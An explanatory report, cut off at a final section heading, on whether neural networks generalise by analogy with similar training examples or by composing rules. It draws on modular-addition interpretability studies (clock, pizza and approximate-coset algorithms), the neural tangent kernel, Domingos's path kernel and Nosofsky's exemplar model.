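# Learning by analogy in neural networks: generalising from similar examples instead of composed rules

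## Rules, stored examples and analogy

Learning by analogy is a proposed explanation of how neural networks answer inputs that were not in their training data. Under this explanation, a network treats a new input much as it treated similar inputs during training, and no part of it represents the general pattern. A more common explanation is that networks learn many small rules and combine them. Psychologists have long debated whether people use rules or analogy, often focusing on the past tense of English verbs.

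Suppose a network has to put "a" or "an" before English nouns, and it receives *ombrel*, a nonce word (one invented to test how a speaker or model treats it). The network could apply the rule that "an" goes before any word beginning with a vowel letter, which gives "an ombrel". It could also choose "an" without a rule about vowels, because *ombrel* resembles *umbrella*, *omelette* and *ombudsman*, which all had "an" in the training data. Both procedures give the same answer, so the answer alone does not show which one the network used.

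For *unifex*, the rule about vowel letters gives "an unifex", while analogy with the closest known nouns, *uniform*, *unicorn* and *university*, gives "a unifex". The second is correct, but this refutes only that one rule. A defender of rules can add an exception for words in *uni-*, or restate the rule in terms of sounds, and the repaired rule also gives "a". Since one can nearly always repair a rule after the fact, experimenters who test rules against analogy have to specify in advance which rules they allow, or else look inside the network.

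A rule states a pattern that applies to every input meeting its condition. Rule composition means producing a complex behaviour by combining simpler rules, for instance by requiring all of them or by choosing one according to context. An exemplar is a particular training example whose trace in the network affects later answers. Similarity-based analogy gives a new input the answer that similar exemplars had, with closer ones counting more. For example, suppose a network choosing between "a" and "an" for the new noun *unifex* has been trained on only three nouns, and that *unifex* has a similarity of 0.8 to *uniform*, 0.7 to *unicorn* and 0.3 to *uncle*. The total is 1.5 for "a" and 0.3 for "an", so the answer is "a". If *uniform* and *unicorn* were removed from the training data, the answer would be "an", because *uncle* would be the only exemplar left. A learned rule does not depend on particular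 neighbours in this way, because any sufficient set of examples could have taught it.

### What training leaves in a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training runs an example through the function, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this for every example in the data, often many times. After training, all that remains of *umbrella* is what its small shifts contributed to the final parameters, mixed in with the shifts from every other word. Nobody writes rules into the network or stores the examples in it.

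This makes "trace" hard to define, but one practical test is to retrain the network without *umbrella* and see whether its answer to *ombrel* changes. Doing that for every example takes far too much computation with a large model, so researchers estimate the effect instead, which they call data attribution. *Bergson* (2026) describes an open-source software library for it. Either account predicts some dependence on training words, since the network would have to learn a rule from examples too. But if the network had learned the vowel rule, *apple* should matter for *ombrel* about as much as *umbrella* does, whereas if it works by likeness, *umbrella* should matter much more.

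A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding, which is adjusted during training. The network processes tokens with nearly the same embedding in nearly the same way, so the similarity that matters is between its internal representations, and this may have little to do with spelling. For each candidate answer, the network computes a score called a logit. It turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each one and dividing by the sum of the results over all candidates. If the logit of "an" exceeds that of "a" by 2, "an" is about 7.4 times as probable. A circuit is a part of the network, between the embeddings and the logits, that carries out an identifiable step of the computation, such as detecting that a word begins with a vowel.

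Embeddings also represent relational analogies geometrically. Unlike similarity-based analogy, relational analogy infers *x* from "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to *x*" using the relation between the terms rather than their surface likeness. *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* (2025), a theory of networks in the style of statistical physics, cites the best-known example, man − woman = king − queen. In the space of the network's internal representations, the step from "woman" to "man" is the same as the step from "queen" to "king", so the four words form the corners of a parallelogram.

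The same work contains a short argument that shows how far this is from grouping things by nearness. Imagine that a network arranged everything it represents like a family tree, in clusters inside larger clusters. Distances in such an arrangement obey a strict condition: for any three items, the distance from A to C is never greater than the larger of the distances from A to B and from B to C. Now take a parallelogram ABCD. Its diagonals satisfy

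AC² + BD² = 2(AB² + BC²),

so the square of the longer diagonal is at least AB² + BC². That diagonal is therefore longer than either side, and the condition fails. A network whose representations were nothing but nested clusters could still answer by likeness, but it would have no room for the parallelogram of kings and queens. (The theory in *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* itself assumes distances of the family-tree sort, and the discussion there treats the missing parallelograms as a gap in the theory.)

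Whether a network responds to a relation or to surface detail can depend on how it learned. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) studies simple networks, multilayer perceptrons, that learn to tell whether two items are the same or different, regardless of what the items look like. Some behave "perceptually", reacting strongly to irrelevant detail and needing exhaustive training to master the task, while others behave "conceptually". According to the paper's mathematical theory, the difference depends on how much training reshapes the network's internal representations. Networks behave conceptually in the rich regime, where training reshapes the representations to suit the task, and perceptually in the lazy regime, where the representations barely change. Experiments with images supported this. Perceptual behaviour is not quite the same as analogy from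 exemplars, but the result suggests that a network's design alone does not determine whether it relies on rules or similarity.

Memorisation and generalisation describe results, not mechanisms. To a first approximation, *The generalization phase diagram* defines a network as memorising if it classifies its training set perfectly but gets no better at anything else. It generalises if it also beats chance on held-out inputs, which are examples kept back from training. A network can generalise from stored examples without using rules, for instance when it answers *ombrel* by analogy with *umbrella*. High accuracy on held-out inputs therefore shows that a network isn't purely memorising, but not whether it uses a rule or a good analogy.

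### Learning by analogy and solving analogies

Much of the research with "analogy" in its title is about puzzles in which a network must complete "*a* is to *b* as *c* is to what?", in words or in pictures. *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* trains networks on raw images. The critical factor was how the experimenters chose and presented the training data, rather than an elaborate architecture. The networks' ability was most robust when they were made to contrast abstract relational structures with one another. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) is a recent example that uses words. According to that theory, solving a verbal analogy amounts to completing a parallelogram like the one with the king and the queen.

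"Learning by analogy" describes how a network generalises on any task, including tasks such as choosing between "a" and "an", where the input contains no analogy. It is different from the ability to solve analogy puzzles. A network might solve these puzzles with a general procedure (take the difference between *a* and *b*, apply it to *c*), which would count as a rule because it works the same way for every puzzle. Another network might put "an" before *ombrel* because the word resembles *umbrella*, yet fail every analogy puzzle. A high score on such puzzles is therefore weak evidence, if any, that a network learned by analogy.

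An older paper by Lampinen, Hsu and McClelland falls between the two subjects. *Analogies Emerge from Learning Dynamics in Neural Networks* starts from the finding that a network trained on several analogous tasks will often form representations that reflect the analogy between them. The analogy lies in the structure of the tasks, and the network learns it during ordinary training. The paper suggests that this might explain why training on several tasks at once is useful, and perhaps also why people notice analogies. The analogy here is relational, but it emerges as the network learns the tasks rather than as it solves an analogy puzzle, so "learning by analogy" need not refer only to surface likeness.

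### Vaintrob and Jaburi's hypothesis

In January 2025 Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher in interpretability (the attempt to explain a network's outputs from its internal workings), published an essay on how networks might build complex behaviour from simple rules joined by AND and OR. At the end, reporting research with Louis Jaburi, he wrote that networks can also learn in ways not "captured by any combination of rule-based circuits", which he called learning by analogy. He wrote that these networks develop "meta-rules" that "operate without ever formalizing their underlying principles". A meta-rule is thus a regularity in a network's behaviour whose underlying principle the network does not represent. He considered this a different kind of learning and hoped that it would make causal analysis of networks simpler in some settings.

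The "any combination" claim has content only if it is about the inside of the network. It cannot be right about outputs, because a separate rule for each input can reproduce any finite list of answers. Vaintrob's own essay describes memorisation this way, as a collection of tiny rules that each accept a single phrase. In the network that chooses articles, for example, "*an* before vowels" might describe the output correctly for ninety-nine words in a hundred, even though no circuit in the network detects vowels. It would then be a meta-rule, meaning a rule that describes the network's behaviour but is not part of its mechanism.

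Vaintrob called his examples preliminary and described none of them. He also left open whether the similarity involved was superficial or relational, and what measurement would distinguish a meta-rule from a very large number of small, overlapping rules. The last question seems to me the hard one, because a rule that covers only a handful of similar inputs begins to look a lot like an exemplar.

He had said he would sketch the results in a follow-up, but the next essay in the series reviewed another group's paper on how a network learns arithmetic from examples in its prompt. It mentioned the work with Jaburi only in passing.

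By October 2026 neither researcher seems to have published the experiments. Vaintrob's later work is on other parts of learning theory. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* he disputes how well singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning, describes real networks. His talk *Statistical theory of learning sparse structure*, given on 3 September 2026, covered toy models trained on data explained by a sparse combination of features, and similar structure in real language models.

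*Mean field sequence*, a later text by Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan, bears indirectly on the hypothesis. It discusses an older theory of extremely wide networks, in which the early layers stay frozen near their random starting values. Such networks can handle problems that some mixture of clustering and linear regression can solve, such as recognising handwritten digits. But they learn only memorising circuits for modular addition (addition that wraps round at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock), at least in the regimes that theorists have worked out. If that is right, similarity between fixed representations is not enough for arithmetic, and an account based on analogy needs representations that training has reshaped.

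Jaburi's other publications range from mathematics to philosophy. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) cites a paper he wrote with Wilson Wu, Jacob Drori and Jason Gross on networks that learn group operations, which include modular addition. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* lists a reading guide to the philosophy of interpretability that he wrote with Kola Ayonrinde. The closest to this report's subject is a 2025 workshop paper with Gonçalo Paulo and others, which applies data attribution to emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that a model can learn from narrow training. Data attribution is well suited to finding exemplars, but the paper is about the misbehaviour and how to reduce it. The hypothesis of January 2025 therefore remains an informal report of early results, and evidence for or against it has to come from other people's experiments.

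The difference between rules and analogy matters for interpretability because a network that answers by analogy may contain no circuit for the rule an observer infers from its behaviour. To explain that behaviour, researchers would then have to identify training examples and a measure of similarity instead. The difference also affects unfamiliar inputs, where a rule still applies whenever its condition holds but analogy provides little guidance if no stored example is similar.

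## How networks combine simple rules

Whether analogy goes beyond rules depends on how much a combination of rules can do. In his January 2025 essay, Vaintrob described such combinations as grammars. A grammar in this sense is any procedure that accepts some strings of symbols and rejects the others. His toy example has two rules: "u" must follow "q", and "i" comes before "e" except after "c". The grammar accepts "quie", which obeys both rules. It rejects "ei" and "qie", which break one rule each, and "qei", which breaks both.

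### AND, OR and memorisation

Grammars can also be probabilistic. Suppose each broken rule halves a string's chance of acceptance, so that "qie" has a chance of 1/2 and "qei" a chance of 1/4. A network exponentiates its logits to get probabilities, so multiplying probabilities amounts to adding logits. Each broken rule adds ln ½, or about −0.69, which puts "qei" at −1.39. Networks can do this addition easily, because one circuit can lower the logit of every continuation that breaks the rule about "q" while another independently does the same for the rule about "ei". If either circuit lowers a logit far enough, that continuation becomes very unlikely whatever the other circuit contributes, as it should when rules are joined by AND.

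Other regularities hold only in some contexts. For example, a sentence is plausible if it is good English or good French, but hardly any sentence is both. The network therefore needs something like a switch, in which one circuit detects the language and later circuits apply its rules. Vaintrob warned that this switch rarely separates the languages completely. In the middle of an English text, a language model will often begin computing French continuations too, and later steps filter them out.

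Adding logits can sometimes imitate a switch. Suppose an English circuit gives every Cyrillic letter a probability of 10⁻²⁰, a logit of about −46, and a Russian circuit does the same to every Latin letter. When the logits are added, every letter gets a penalty of about −46 from one circuit or the other. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the combined grammar accepts both English and Russian. Vaintrob thought that large models mostly switch early instead, because the two languages can then share circuits, such as those for mathematics.

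Pure memorisation, which uses a tiny rule for each training example, is an extreme case of OR. Algorithms can fall anywhere between that and a few rules that always apply. For example, a program that conjugates French verbs might have one subroutine for each class of regular verbs and a separate entry for every irregular verb. Vaintrob generally expected an algorithm to generalise less the more it depends on context, but he allowed that some algorithms could generalise very well even though they consist of many pieces that each work on only a small batch of inputs.

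### Modular addition and grokking

The best understood example of a learned algorithm is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Where Do Features Come From?*, list four ways to work out what time it is five hours after nine: count up hour by hour, add 9 and 5 and subtract 12, remember the answer, or picture the hour hand turning. All four give two o'clock, so researchers had to look inside trained networks to see which method the networks use. Researchers usually replace the 12 hours with a prime number *p*, such as 59 or 113.

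*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay from January 2026, describes the standard experiment. A small network trains on perhaps 30% of all possible pairs of numbers. It soon gets every training pair right, but does no better than chance on the held-out pairs. If training continues on the same data, accuracy on the held-out pairs eventually jumps to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps. Power and colleagues reported this delayed jump in 2022 and named it grokking.

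The network's embeddings change at about the same time. Early in training they have little visible structure, but by the time the network generalises, they place the numbers around circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces how this happens in two-layer networks. Each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies, where a frequency is how far round the circle each step from one number to the next goes. One frequency comes to dominate in each neuron, and the starting values largely determine which one. Weight decay, which constantly pulls all parameters towards zero, later removes what remains of the others and leaves a clean circular representation.

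### The clock

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network does with its circles. At frequency *k*, it represents the number *a* by the point at *ka*/*p* of a full turn, recorded as a cosine and a sine. It multiplies the coordinates of *a* and *b* in a way that adds their angles. It then scores each candidate answer *c* by how close its angle is to the total, using cos(2π*k*(*a*+*b*−*c*)/*p*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. Since the network has several circles with different frequencies, the logit is the sum of their scores:

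logit(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a*+*b*−*c*)/*p*).

When *p* = 7, the sum 3 + 5 = 8 wraps round to 1. With frequencies 1 and 2, the scores are as follows (the last column is for a variant explained below).

| Candidate *c* | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Clock total | Pizza total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| **1** | 1.00 | 1.00 | **2.00** | **0.85** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
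| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.34 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.42 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.42 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.34 |

Frequency 1 alone scores the correct answer, 1, highest, but only by 0.38 over its neighbours 0 and 2. Frequency 2 puts the numbers round the circle in the order 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the neighbours of 1 are 4 and 5, and 0 and 2 score badly. Together the two frequencies give the correct answer a logit of 2 and the best wrong answers logits of about 0.40, so the correct answer has a probability of 59%. If the network multiplies all its logits by ten, the correct answer becomes almost nine million times as probable as either of the best wrong answers.

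Adding frequency 3 would raise the correct answer to 3 and put every wrong answer at −0.5. This fits a result that Edelman and colleagues proved for a simplified network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron squares its input. Among all weights of a given total size, those that separate right from wrong answers by the largest margin are pure sine waves, and every frequency appears among them. Training with light regularisation (a mild penalty on large weights) is known to tend towards the largest margin, which gives a reason for the circles, though it may not be the whole reason. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) points out that even though sines and cosines can represent modular addition, it does not follow that training must discover them, and treats this as a question that earlier work had not fully answered.

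The clock algorithm is a clear case of rule composition. At each frequency, the network applies the same procedure to every pair of numbers, whether or not that pair was in the training data. It chooses a candidate answer only if that answer scores well on all the circles.

### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change of design could lead to a different procedure. They trained two one-layer transformers on sums modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which sets how much each token draws on the others. In the other, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always counted equally. The second network had no easy way to multiply its inputs, so it averaged them and calculated inside the circle, like the toppings on a pizza.

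The point halfway between two numbers on a clock face lies in the direction of half their sum, or exactly opposite it. Halfway between 3 and 5 is 4, which is half their sum, but halfway between 11 and 1 is 12, while half their sum is 6. Doubling the angle removes this ambiguity, since twice 6 and twice 12 both come to 12 on the clock. A network can double an angle using absolute values, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. Absolute values are easy to build from ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero. Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling by running the layer on every possible input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later examined how the layer does this and described the computation as numerical integration.

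The pizza's score for one circle is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(π*k*(*a*−*b*)/*p*)|, the distance of the midpoint from the centre. If two numbers lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre, which gives no information about the answer. On a clock face, 1 + 7, 2 + 8 and 3 + 9 have different answers but the same midpoint. When *p* is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so in exact arithmetic one circle would still rank the correct answer first. But the margin for nearly opposite numbers is so small that slight inaccuracies can change which answer ranks first. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the multipliers for the two circles are 0.62 and 0.22, and the margin falls from 1.60 for the clock to 0.51 for the pizza.

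Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the trained network to see what each contributed. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The one-circle error rate of about two thirds is higher than the one third that Vaintrob's essay gives for each circuit, but this test may understate what one circle can do because the network learned to use its circles together.

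Vaintrob compared the circuits to witnesses who vote, and the comparison still works with the lower figure. Guessing among 59 answers would be right less than 2% of the time, so a circuit that is right a third of the time is useful as long as the circuits' mistakes don't coincide. The pizza circuit also gives its smallest logits where it is least reliable, so its mistakes have less effect on the total. Vaintrob counted this as a combination by OR, because each circuit is reliable for some pairs and not for others. It could also be called AND, because the winning answer has to satisfy the circles jointly. The network adds logits in either case, so the choice between AND and OR is partly a matter of description.

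These results come from a selected group of networks. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular only if its embeddings passed a strict test. About 34% of their successful one-layer transformers passed, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The rest also reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums, but some arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left to later work.

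### One algorithm behind both

For two years the clock and the pizza were the standard evidence that networks trained on identical data can learn different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. That theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it must be one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must therefore be 10, the only one in both lists.

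A prime modulus cannot be split into smaller factors, so the theorem cannot apply exactly. Networks instead use approximate versions of the lists, which McCracken and colleagues call approximate cosets. Each is a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle of a given frequency. In the example of 3 + 5 modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives them to 4, 1 and 5. The only number in both sets is 1, the correct answer.

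This also explains why a few frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For sums modulo 113, their formula gives four. Four frequencies chosen at random have at least a 50% chance of making the correct logit exceed every other by more than 0.4. For a modulus ten times as large, six frequencies give the same chance of a proportionate margin. A single frequency can work, but its margins are so small that trained networks rarely use just one.

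McCracken and colleagues tested the account on transformers and simpler multilayer perceptrons with one to four layers, using prime and composite moduli. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves of the predicted form, accuracy on the task generally did not fall. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly, as expected if they were approximating the theorem. The researchers don't know why perceptrons with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding use all the available frequencies, or why adding either an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful.

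In a second paper by much the same group, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. They found the same disc of midpoints in the first layer of both, including the supposed clock, and write that the pure clock representation "does not occur naturally in practice". A perceptron that receives the two embeddings side by side forms a doughnut shape instead, but flattening the doughnut gives the disc. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, the two accounts fit together because both kinds of network have pizza-like neurons in the first layer, and the multiplications of the clock appear in later layers and in the logits.

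So even the best example of rule composition relies on a kind of similarity, since each circle gives more weight to numbers near the answer. But this similarity doesn't depend on remembered examples. A circle's frequency determines the distances between numbers on it, and a network with the right circles can add 3 and 5 without storing any similar pair from training.

The algorithm also appears outside small transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same kind of periodic features in an image generator that learned modular sums from pictures. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* describe related mechanisms in language models.

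### The case for rule composition

*Deep learning as program synthesis* makes the strongest case that networks find algorithms for much more than clock arithmetic, which alone would tell us little about learning in general. It hypothesises that training amounts to a search for simple programs that explain the data, where a program is a solution built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. The limit on inputs is essential because a piece that could take in the whole problem might just be a lookup table.

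The essay's main evidence from a realistic network comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied in 2020. They followed the connections between its layers and found, for instance, that a detector for dog heads receives strong input from detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A car detector combines input from detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, each in the right position. The network uses the same edge detectors for many objects, whereas a lookup table would need separate entries for each.

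There is also a mathematical argument for composition. To approximate an arbitrary smooth function of *d* inputs with error ε, a network needs at least on the order of ε^(−*d*/*r*) parameters, where *r* measures how smooth the function is. With *r* = 2 and an error of 0.1, that is about 10⁵ parameters for ten inputs and 10⁵⁰ for a hundred. A photograph has around a million inputs, yet networks classify photographs with far fewer parameters than this formula requires, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. The essay proposes that this structure is composition, in which the problem breaks down into small steps. It cites theorems showing that some functions a deep network can represent compactly would need exponentially many parameters in a shallow one.

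This argument shows that some structure must exist, but it could be something other than composition, as acknowledged in the essay. If photographs differ in only a few ways that matter, a network could represent each one with a short list of numbers and compare new photographs with those it has seen. The relevant *d* would then be the length of that list, and prediction by similarity would also avoid the enormous parameter counts. The theorems about depth are better evidence for composition, but many of them concern functions that mathematicians constructed for the proofs.

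The essay acknowledges that fully understood networks are rare and that modular addition might be a special case. It responds to the messiness of most networks by comparing them to a microprocessor. In 2017 Jonas and Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip running Atari games, for example by disabling single transistors and seeing what went wrong. They failed to work out how the chip functioned, even though it was running programs. Messy internals therefore neither refute nor support the hypothesis, and someone who believes that the mess conceals a comparison with stored examples could make the same argument.

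### Could any mechanism lie outside rules?

Vaintrob claimed, in discussing meta-rules, that some learning can't be captured by any combination of rule-based circuits. Read literally, this conflicts with his own definition of a grammar, which covers any yes/no function on strings, so no network's answers could fall outside every grammar. He mentions, for example, a grammar that accepts a string only if it is a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture.

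The claim means something only if the rules have to be local and limited in number. Vaintrob informally calls a grammar local if a program can check a string one symbol at a time while keeping a running record of what it has read. He counts the grammar as more complicated the more the program has to track. With these limits, the claim is that no short combination of local rules comes close to matching what the network does.

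In *The generalization phase diagram*, Vaintrob proposes measuring how short a program for a task can be by finding, for each error rate, the size of the smallest program that makes no more errors than that. His toy task is to classify ten-letter strings according to lists of exceptional prefixes. With a 26-letter alphabet, a program can remove about four percentage points of error by storing 26 two-letter prefixes. Removing the next four points requires 676 three-letter prefixes, and the four after that require 17,576 four-letter prefixes. Memorising therefore requires ever larger increases in program size for the same reduction in error, whereas rule-like knowledge removes a lot of error with a small increase.

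Researchers could apply the same measure to a network suspected of learning by analogy. They would choose the permitted rules in advance and see how closely larger and larger combinations of them reproduce the network's answers to new inputs, including its mistakes. They would then do the same with a model that stores training examples and compares new inputs with them. The result would favour analogy if the rules matched the network well only once there were nearly as many rules as training examples, while a simple measure of similarity predicted its answers from the start. Retraining the network without a few exemplars should lead to the same conclusion. For instance, a network that uses the circles for modular addition should give much the same answers whichever pairs it was trained on, provided there were enough of them.

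Generalising by analogy, which means comparing an input with stored examples, also seems to be composition by the definition in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, because it consists of simple steps, such as multiplying and adding, that each take few inputs. But it can differ from a rule-based program in how it grows. A program that compares new inputs with stored ones gets longer with every example it keeps, and a full table of sums modulo 113 has 12,769 entries. The clock algorithm needs only a handful of frequencies, and their number increases with the logarithm of the modulus.

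It is also very hard to prove that no short combination of rules exists. Vaintrob notes that finding the smallest program for a task is computationally intractable in general, though he hoped that sampling methods from physics would give usable estimates. Researchers can report only that they have looked and found none, and a network may still be following a short set of rules that nobody has thought of yet. For example, the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition looked unrelated in 2023, and it took two years for someone to find a description that covered both. The case for analogy therefore has to rest mainly on how well similarity to training examples predicts what networks do, and only secondarily on the failure of particular rules.

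## Prediction as a vote among similar examples

The simplest way for a network to answer by analogy is to take a weighted vote among stored examples, like the one that decided between "a unifex" and "an unifex". Psychologists developed formulas for such votes decades before large neural networks existed. Similar formulas describe some trained networks and show which tasks a vote cannot solve.

### The Generalized Context Model

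In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky published the Generalized Context Model, which describes how people sort things into categories. It assumes that a person remembers individual examples together with their categories. The probability of putting a new item *x* in category A is then

P(A | *x*) = Σₐ exp(−*c*·*d*(*x*,*a*)) / Σᵢ exp(−*c*·*d*(*x*,*i*)),

where *a* runs over the remembered examples in A and *i* over all remembered examples. The distance between two items is *d*, and *c* sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance.

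The invented adjective *perious* could become *periousness* or *periosity*. Suppose that *serious* and *imperious*, which take *-ness*, are at distance 1 from it, and that *curious*, *generous* and *pompous*, which take *-ity*, are at distance 2. With *c* = 1, each close word has a vote of e⁻¹, or 0.37, and each distant word a vote of e⁻², or 0.14. The totals are 0.74 for *-ness* and 0.41 for *-ity*, so the probability of *periousness* is about 0.64, even though more of the neighbours take *-ity*.

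The result depends on *c* as well as on the neighbours. If *c* is 0, distance has no effect and the three *-ity* words win with 60% of the vote. If *c* is 2, *-ness* gets 83%. The two endings tie at about *c* = 0.41. Two speakers who have the same vocabulary and judge distance the same way could prefer different nouns because their values of *c* differ, so a researcher who fits the model to someone's answers has to estimate *c* from them.

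Nosofsky's distance also weights each property of an item to represent how much attention a person pays to it. For *perious*, the ending might have a large weight and the first letter a small one. Linguists have since fitted Nosofsky's model to the suffixes that the language model GPT-J gives to invented adjectives. The attention layers of language models like GPT-J weight the words of a prompt by a similar ratio of exponentials.

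### Kernels and the lazy regime

A neural network keeps no list of examples, so any vote among them has to take place through its parameters. The mathematics of kernels explains how this is possible. A kernel machine predicts

*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ αᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ),

where the kernel *K* measures the similarity between the new input and training example *i*, and αᵢ is a coefficient that training determines. The coefficients can be negative, so an example can also count against an answer. Redundancy matters less than in Nosofsky's model. Ten copies of one example have ten votes there, but a kernel machine fitted to reproduce the training answers shares a single coefficient among the copies.

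To see how a network can behave like this, consider one small training step on the example *umbrella*. The step changes each parameter in proportion to how strongly that parameter affects the network's answer to *umbrella*. The same changes also move its answer to *ombrel*, by an amount proportional to

*K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ).

Here ∇*f*(*x*), the gradient, lists how sensitive the answer to *x* is to each parameter, and the dot means multiplying two such lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the answers to *umbrella* and *ombrel* depend on the same parameters in the same way, training on *umbrella* changes both by almost the same amount. If they depend on different parameters, the answer to *ombrel* stays the same. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler named this measure of similarity the neural tangent kernel in 2018.

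The kernel usually changes as the parameters change, but in the lazy regime it hardly changes at all. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) explains that the parameters of an infinitely wide network can stay very close to their starting values throughout training, given a suitable scale for those values and a suitable learning rate. Training is then equivalent to fitting a kernel machine with a fixed kernel. This is a very pure form of similarity-based analogy, because the network adds a weighted vote of the training examples to its initial answer, and its measure of similarity comes from its design, not from the task.

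Predicting by a vote among similar examples also takes a lot of data when the function is complex. According to *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026), a fully connected network with *d* inputs learning this way can learn only the linear part of a function from about *d* examples, at most a quadratic approximation from about *d*², and so on for higher powers. A network with 1,000 inputs would therefore need around a million examples to learn a function that depends on products of two inputs, and around a billion for products of three. Networks can avoid this limit by learning features suited to the task, or by being designed to process small regions of the input separately with the same weights.

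*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) points out that practical networks have finite width, and that the best of them perform much better than kernel machines built from their random starting values. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats lazy and rich learning as ends of a continuum and finds that intermediate regimes sometimes generalise best. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) questions the word "lazy" after analysing in detail how features evolve in that regime. The fixed kernel is therefore best seen as a limiting case that theorists can solve.

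### Domingos's claim about all networks

A much broader claim comes from Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. He let the kernel change during training and added up its values from start to finish, which gives what he called the path kernel:

*K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) = ∫ ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ) d*t*.

If the training steps are infinitely small, the trained network's answer is

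*f*(*x*) = Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) + *b*,

where *b* is its answer before training. The proof needs only the chain rule of calculus, and the network can have any number of layers. Domingos concluded that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples. He also doubted the common view that deep networks discover new representations of their data. If he was right, every network trained in this way generalises by comparing inputs with examples, and there is little left to test.

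The formula shows how a network can predict by analogy without keeping a growing list of examples. The network superimposes all its training examples in the same parameters, so, as Domingos noted, neither the storage space nor the time needed for an answer grows with the number of examples.

The main objection is that his coefficients *a*ᵢ depend on the new input *x*. Each coefficient is an average, over the course of training, of how strongly the loss (the measure of error) pushed on example *i*, with more weight on the moments when *x* and *x*ᵢ were most similar. Suppose the push from one example is 1 in the first half of training and 0.2 in the second. An input that resembles the example only in the first half gets a coefficient of 1, and one that resembles it equally strongly but only in the second half gets 0.2. Both inputs have the same path kernel with the example, but the example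 has five times as much influence on the first input.

The coefficients of an ordinary kernel machine don't depend on *x*, under the definition used by Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*. Domingos acknowledged in a remark after his proof that his coefficients differ in this way, but thought they played much the same role as the usual ones. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found the dependence hard to interpret and preferred to stop the derivation one step earlier. At each moment of training, the rate at which the network's answers change is exactly a kernel machine. The finished network adds up a long series of these machines, each with a different kernel.

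Others have made the result more exact. Bell and colleagues derived a version for training steps of ordinary size. It reduces to a single kernel machine for classifiers trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, provided that the untrained network gives every input the same output. However, its kernel treats training examples differently from new inputs. Guo and colleagues extended Domingos's formula to training on random batches, including with the widely used Adam method. Their version gives the network's expected output, with an error that shrinks as the learning rate decreases. It assumes smoother neurons than the common ReLU.

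These formulas apply however a network solves its task, so they don't settle whether it uses rules or analogy. A network with smooth neurons that learned the clock algorithm by gradient descent would also have a path kernel, and one could write its answers as sums over training examples. Such a sum shows how training produced an answer, but the finished network could still contain a rule, because the kernel itself might express one. A kernel's measure of similarity can also differ greatly from surface likeness. In an example from Domingos, the peaks of a sine wave can be very far apart as inputs and still be close in terms of gradients. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a network's measure of similarity existed before training or whether the task shaped it.

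### What fixed similarity cannot do

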